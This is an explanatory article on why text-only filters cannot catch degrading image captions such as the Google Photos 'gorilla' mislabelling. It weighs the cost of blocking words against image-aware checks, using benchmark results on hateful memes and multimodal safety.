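Developers often run captions and tags through a text-only filter before anyone sees them. The filter may be a list of banned words or a language model that scores how offensive a text is. Because neither takes the picture as input, even a perfect filter of this kind can't distinguish a dehumanizing label from a correct one with the same wording.

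### One caption, two pictures

The caption "a gorilla sitting on a bench" is correct for a picture of a gorilla and degrading for a picture of a man. The text is the same in both cases, so a text-only filter must either pass both captions, which lets the insult reach the user, or block both, which removes a correct description of the gorilla.

The filter's verdict depends only on the caption, but the harm also depends on the picture. If the same caption is harmful on one picture and harmless on another, the filter must be wrong about one of them. A larger language model would not help, because the picture would still be missing from its input. A random verdict would not help either, because a filter that blocked the caption 30% of the time would block 30% of the insults and 30% of the correct descriptions.

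A filter that reads only the text also cannot detect when a caption leaves out a person. The caption "a red coat on a street corner" could describe a photo of someone wearing the coat or of a coat left on a railing.

A filter that reads only the text can't distinguish a correct caption from a harmful one if the two are identical, but longer captions may contain clues. A filter could reasonably block "a gorilla in a hooded sweatshirt taking a selfie at a concert", because the other details suggest a person, and pass "a gorilla eating leaves". However, after wrongly writing "gorilla", a captioning model may go on to describe leaves that aren't in the picture, leaving the filter without those clues. A list of separate tags is more likely to keep them.

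### What blocking a word costs

Suppose that an image system writes a million captions like "a gorilla sitting on a bench" and that 50 of them describe people. Passing them all lets through 50 degrading captions. Blocking them all stops those 50 but loses 999,950 correct ones. If *H* is the harm of one degrading caption and *L* is the loss from one missing correct caption, blocking pays only if

50*H* > 999,950*L*, or *H*/*L* > 19,999

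A degrading caption would therefore have to be about 20,000 times as bad as a lost caption. The filter's accuracy does not help with this choice, because a filter that passed everything would be right 99.995% of the time.

If a share *q* of the captions describe people, blocking pays when *H*/*L* is greater than (1 − *q*)/*q*.

| Captions per million that describe people | How many times as bad an error must be for blocking to pay |
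|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9 |
| 5,000 | 199 |
| 500 | 1,999 |
| 50 | 19,999 |
| 5 | 199,999 |

The first row might apply to the gorilla with the selfie, and the fourth to the gorilla on the bench. A filter that blocked only captions with suspicious clues would lose far fewer correct captions but miss every error without such a clue. The table also shows that a block becomes harder to justify as image recognition improves, so the same block could be sensible in a product's first year and excessive five years later.

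Google followed this kind of reasoning when it removed primate labels from its photo app, as did Margaret Mitchell when she defended the decision in The New York Times. Google has not published an error rate or quantified either downside, so outsiders cannot check the calculation.

A ratio of 20,000 is not absurd for a photo app. Someone who can't find a gorilla by searching can scroll to the day of the zoo visit, whereas labelling a Black person "gorilla" is a serious insult that also demeans other Black people. The ratio would be much lower for a wildlife researcher sorting forest camera pictures, because finding gorillas is the purpose of the software. It would also be lower for a blind zoo visitor, who may have no other way of finding out which animal is behind the glass.

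A filter can also replace a word instead of blocking the caption, but the new word has to suit both pictures. "An animal sitting on a bench" fits the gorilla but is still degrading for the man. "A figure sitting on a bench" is harmless for both but gives the user very little information. Google's older camera alert, "Activity or animal", was the same kind of compromise.

### What the words alone reveal

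Text-only filters work well when the words do harm whatever the picture shows. Racial slurs are the clearest case. Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020), in *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, removed memes with slurs from a dataset meant to test understanding of pictures and text together, because detecting a slur requires only the text. Text-only filters can also catch explicit comparisons. "A man who looks like an ape" mentions both the person and the animal, so the picture isn't needed to identify whom the comparison insults.

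Even explicit dehumanization can be hard for language models to recognise. Zhang, Harris and Moosavi (2024), in *Beyond Hate Speech*, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 906 texts that annotators had marked as dehumanizing. When the researchers mixed these with an equal number of other texts, some hateful and some not, GPT-4 classified 80% correctly. When all the other texts were hateful, its accuracy fell to 70%. Guessing would give 50% in both tests. Without examples to follow, Llama 2 called almost everything dehumanizing and did little better than guessing.

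The 70% figure understates how well these models work as filters, because a company that blocks all hate speech doesn't need to know which kind it has blocked. The test behind the 80% figure is closer to a filter's task, although some of the other texts in it were also hateful. A more worrying result is that the GPT models tended to exaggerate dehumanization in hate speech about gay and transgender people, and to miss it in texts about immigrants and refugees. A simpler method, which measured how close a text was to words such as "rats" and "cockroaches", was right only 44% of the time on the mixed texts.

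Newer language models probably do better on such texts, but many definitions of hate speech exclude a bare caption. In *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write an explicit definition of hate-based rhetoric that could guide a test. Under this definition, the text must refer to a target group and express hate toward it, for instance by comparing the group to animals. "A gorilla sitting on a bench" doesn't refer to any group of people, so a filter that applied the definition perfectly would pass it.

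An expert who reviewed this definition gave it 1 out of 5 for clarity, so it is not an authoritative standard. But requiring a target is sensible for text. Without that requirement, a filter would have to treat every mention of an ape as potential hate speech, including those in zoology textbooks.

### When a different picture reverses the verdict

Kiela and colleagues at Facebook built their dataset around cases in which neither the picture nor the text alone is enough to identify hate speech. Their example is the sentence "love the way you smell today", which is friendly over a picture of roses and mean over a picture of a skunk. Their definition of hate speech covers attacks based on race, religion, disability and several other characteristics, and includes comparing people to animals.

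Annotators started with memes from public social media groups and rebuilt them with licensed stock photographs. For each hateful meme, they then looked for a new picture that would make it harmless with the same text, and for new text that would make it harmless with the same picture. They called these versions "benign confounders". *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025) reproduces one such pair, in which the word "blast" suggests an explosion when the picture shows a man in traditional dress and a good time when it shows friends at a party. The dataset has 10,000 memes, and half of the test set is hateful.

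| Method | Accuracy on the test set |
|---|---|
| Best model using only the picture | 52.7% |
| Model using only the text | 62.8% |
| Average of separate picture and text scores | 63.2% |
| Best model using both together | 69.5% |
| Trained human annotators | 84.7% |

A fifth of the test set consists of harmless memes made by replacing the picture in a hateful one. If the hateful originals are also in the test set, a text-only model must get one of each pair wrong, so its accuracy cannot exceed 80%. The text-only model that was tested scored well below that but still beat guessing, partly because a tenth of the test set was hateful in the text or picture alone, and partly because some words and topics are more common in hateful memes.

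Machine captions contain fewer of these clues. Someone who makes a hateful meme chooses words to insult a target, whereas a captioning model that mistakes a man for a gorilla writes the same plain sentence it would write for a gorilla. So the text-only result for memes is probably better than a filter would achieve on mistaken captions.

Averaging the two separate scores hardly helped, and it would fail on the bench caption. The photograph of a man and the sentence about a gorilla are each harmless alone, so both scores and their average would be low. Combining two filters works better if they detect facts instead of harm. If one detects a person in the picture and the other detects an animal word in the text, the combination is a reason for suspicion.

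Models that use both picture and text have improved considerably since 2020. In *ExPO-HM*, Mei, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a small vision-language model first on a written moderation policy, then to identify who a meme attacks and how, and finally to judge whether it is hateful. The model's F1 score on Hateful Memes, averaged over the hateful and harmless classes, rose from 65.9 before this training to 81.1 after it. F1 combines the share of hateful memes a model finds with the share of the memes it flags that are hateful. It is not interchangeable with accuracy, but the result suggests that trained models have come fairly close to the annotators of 2020.

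Models without special training vary more. *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (2026) tested several leading general-purpose models on 354 memes from another dataset, HarMeme. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, classified 78.8% correctly, while Kimi K2.6 was barely better than chance at separating harmful memes from harmless ones.

*Unpacking Hateful Memes* (2025) also found that models using both picture and text consistently did better than those using only one. In its tests, a version of CLIP given only the picture did much better than one given only the text. CLIP can read some of the words printed on a meme, so the picture-only test was partly a test of picture and text together. This may explain why the result differs from the 2020 one, in which pictures alone were nearly useless.

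These scores come from tests in which harmful examples are common, but degrading captions are rare in practice. A detector that caught all 50 errors in a million gorilla captions would still block about 10,000 correct captions if it wrongly flagged 1% of them. Blocking every gorilla caption would lose about a hundred times as many correct ones, but a detector with 80% accuracy on memes could do far worse than this one.

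### Moderation models that see the image

A company that sends both picture and caption to a moderation service may still get a verdict based only on the words. OpenAI's current moderation model accepts images and, according to its documentation, uses them to detect violence, self-harm and most sexual content, but the categories for hate and harassment are "Text only". If a picture of a man is captioned "a gorilla sitting on a bench", the hate score therefore depends on the caption alone and would be the same if the picture showed a gorilla.

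*Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) tested other commercial services on images that are harmless separately but harmful when combined. It reports that services from OpenAI, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent caught between 10% and 30% of the harmful combinations. General-purpose models did much better, catching 59% (GPT-5.4), 64% (Claude Opus 4.6) and 71% (Gemini 3.1 Pro), but each also wrongly flagged about a tenth of the harmless combinations. These tests combined pictures with pictures, so they are only indirect evidence about captions.

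Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues at Apple (2026) tested combinations of pictures and text more directly in *VLSU*. They collected 8,187 pairs and had people judge the picture, the text and the combination separately as safe, borderline or unsafe. One pair combines a picture of a rooftop with the sentence "I've always wondered what falling feels like." Models were right about 90% of the time when the picture and text were each plainly unsafe. When both were safe and only the combination was unsafe, accuracy fell to between 20% and 55%. Picking one of the three verdicts at random would give 33%.

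In about a third of their errors on combinations of a picture and text, the models had classified each part correctly on its own. A model might, for example, detect a man in the picture and recognise the word "gorilla" but fail to connect the word with the man.

In *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026) isolated this failure with pairs of nearly identical pictures. In one pair, only the colour of a traffic light differs, and the text is a question about whether it is safe to cross. Three open models answered a question about the changed detail correctly for both pictures in 48 to 51 of the 60 pairs, but gave the right safety verdict for both in only 15 to 28. In 61 of the 78 cases where a model judged an unsafe picture to be safe, it had correctly identified the detail that made the picture unsafe.

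Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues traced the loss to where the model passes information from the picture to the text that follows. When they strengthened that connection, the model caught 32 of 59 hazards it had missed. Their examples concern physical danger rather than insults, but a check that reads a caption together with its image depends on a similar connection.

The same researchers also changed one word of the question while keeping the picture the same, as in standing "behind" or "beyond" a railing at the edge of a cliff. The three models judged 43, 39 and 28 of these 57 pairs correctly with the picture, but only 23, 16 and 10 without it. Replacing the picture with a written description brought the scores back up to 42, 38 and 24. A text-only judge can therefore do almost as well as one that sees the picture, if it has an accurate description. This offers little help with mistaken captions,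 because the description itself may be wrong, and the same model might well write "gorilla" again if it described the picture a second time.

### Animals that stand for people

A picture of an animal can also insult people who are not in it. *AnimalFarm* (Chu, Leng and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI-generated TikTok image of a gorilla in a pink wig that mocked Black women and drew 3.9 million views before it was removed. "A gorilla in a pink wig" would be an accurate caption, so a check that only compared the caption with the picture would find nothing wrong. A person detector would not flag the image either, because it shows no person.

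Chu and colleagues tested detectors on 4,370 generated images in which cats, rabbits, foxes, pigs or a toy character stood for people in a hateful scene. Human annotators had judged every image hateful. GPT-5.5 identified 73.9% of them, Gemini 3.1 Flash 67.7% and Claude Haiku 4.5 42.5%. LlavaGuard, a model built for image safety, identified 28.0%. GPT-5.5 is no longer OpenAI's newest model, and its successors may do better.

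Two commercial moderation services did even worse. They missed all 30 original images with human figures, on which many of the animal versions were based, so replacing people with animals cannot explain their failure. A service whose hate category ignored images would produce the same result.

In one remedy in *AnimalFarm*, a vision-language model first describes the scene, including clothing, props and actions. A language model then rewrites the description with people in place of the animals, and a final step uses only the text to classify the rewritten scene as hateful or not. On a test set of 3,495 hateful and 3,650 harmless images, this method found 92.7% of the hateful ones, compared with 69.2% without the rewriting step. A small model trained specially for the task found 97.2%.

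This doesn't contradict the impossibility argument, because the first step has access to the picture and describes it in the text. When the description left out a small prop or some writing in the background, the final judge could not recover it, which accounts for some of the 255 missed images.

However, the rewriting step would not help when a person is mislabelled. It would turn "a gorilla sitting on a bench" into "a man sitting on a bench", which is harmless whether the picture shows a gorilla or a man. A filter for hateful animal characters may not catch mistaken animal labels, and vice versa.

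The method wrongly flagged only three of the 3,650 harmless images (0.08%), which is encouraging for image-aware filters in general. If a check on captions had the same detection and false-alarm rates, then in every million captions it would stop about 46 of the 50 degrading ones and lose about 820 correct ones. The check would be worthwhile if a degrading caption were at least 18 times as bad as a lost correct one, compared with 20,000 times for blocking the word. Nobody has shown that a check on captions can achieve these rates, and the true false-alarm rate could be nearly three times as high because the estimate is based on only three false alarms.

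### Avoiding a word when a person is present

Google considered a simpler image-aware rule in 2015, when Yonatan Zunger told Alciné that the company was working on "words to be careful about in photos of people". Business Insider's *A major flaw in Google's algorithm allegedly tagged two black people's faces* (2015) reproduces the exchange. Such a rule needs a list of words and a program that detects people. If the program detects a person, the product hides the listed words. Otherwise it shows them, so most pictures of gorillas keep their labels.

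Zunger also described how this kind of rule fails. After Google's first repairs, searches could still return photos in which the software had "failed to recognize that there was a face there at all". Alciné reported that two photos still appeared under "gorilla". If all 80 or so pictures of his friend had appeared there before, the repairs had removed nearly all of them. Google then removed the word from the app, a fix that did not depend on finding a face.

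The rule lets an error through only if the system mislabels a person and the person detector also misses them. The number of errors that remain is

errors with the rule = errors without it × share of mislabelled people whom the detector misses

If the detector misses 1% of mislabelled people, the 50 errors in a million captions fall to 0.5. If it misses half of them, 25 errors remain. This is quite possible even if the detector misses only 1% of people overall, because the captioning system and the detector can fail on the same pictures.

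Suppose 1% of photographs of people are dark or blurred, and the detector misses half of the people in those but only 0.5% in the rest. Its overall miss rate is then about 1%. If all the gorilla labels occur in the dark or blurred photographs, half of them will get past the rule. A developer who multiplied the two overall error rates would expect the rule to cut the number of gorilla labels a hundredfold, when it would only halve it. The developer has to test the detector on people the system has already mislabelled to find out how well the rule works.

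The rule also removes some correct labels, because some animal pictures include people, such as visitors next to a gorilla enclosure or a keeper holding a young monkey. The figures in the table are based on the assumption that a fifth of correctly labelled gorilla pictures also include a person.

| Policy | Degrading captions that remain | Correct captions lost |
|---|---|---|
| Pass every caption | 50 | 0 |
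| Avoid the word if a person is detected; detector misses 1% of mislabelled people | 0.5 | about 200,000 |
| The same rule; detector misses half of them | 25 | about 200,000 |
| Block the word everywhere | 0 | 999,950 |

With the better detector, blocking the word everywhere as well would lose another 800,000 correct captions and prevent half an error. To justify that, a degrading caption would have to be 1.6 million times as bad as the loss of a correct one. With the worse detector, blocking the word everywhere would prevent 25 errors, and the ratio needed would be about 32,000. The case for removing a word completely therefore depends on how often the person check fails on the pictures that lead to degrading captions.

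Developers can make shared failures less likely by using a detector that looks for whole bodies, which can find someone facing away from the camera when a face detector cannot. They can also set it to treat even a slight chance of a person as a reason to avoid the word "gorilla". A detector this sensitive will sometimes mistake a gorilla for a person, but each such error removes only one correct label, so a setting far too sensitive for counting people may suit this purpose.

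Comparing where the system detects the animal and the person would preserve some correct animal labels in pictures that contain both. If the system links "gorilla" to one part of the picture and detects a person in another, both words can stay. If the two regions coincide, the product should drop the animal word. This would work for a keeper standing beside a gorilla, but less well for one holding a baby gorilla against her chest, because the regions would overlap.

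A detector that reduces errors overall can increase the ratio between two groups' error rates. Suppose that equal numbers of Black and white people use a product, and that it mislabels 40 Black people and 10 white people as gorillas. If the detector misses half of the cases involving Black people and a tenth of those involving white people, 20 Black people and one white person still receive the label. Errors have fallen by more than half, but Black people are now 20 times as likely as white people to be mislabelled, up from four times. The company should measure the detector's misses by group as well as in total.

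The list of words needs as much care as the detector. Zunger noted that the list would depend on the language, and it also depends on local history, since "baboon" is a common racist insult in South Africa. Object words are harder to list. "Mannequin" is suspicious on a picture of a person, but "chair" or "coat" usually refers to something else in the picture, and removing all such words would make the captions useless.

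A similar rule can catch captions that leave out a person, which no list of banned words can do. If the detector finds a person and the caption contains no word for one, the system can generate a new caption or add "person". This would correct "a red coat on a street corner" whenever the detector found the wearer. It would also add passers-by to captions of buildings unless the developer set a minimum size for detected people, and it would fail when the detector and the captioning model missed the same person.
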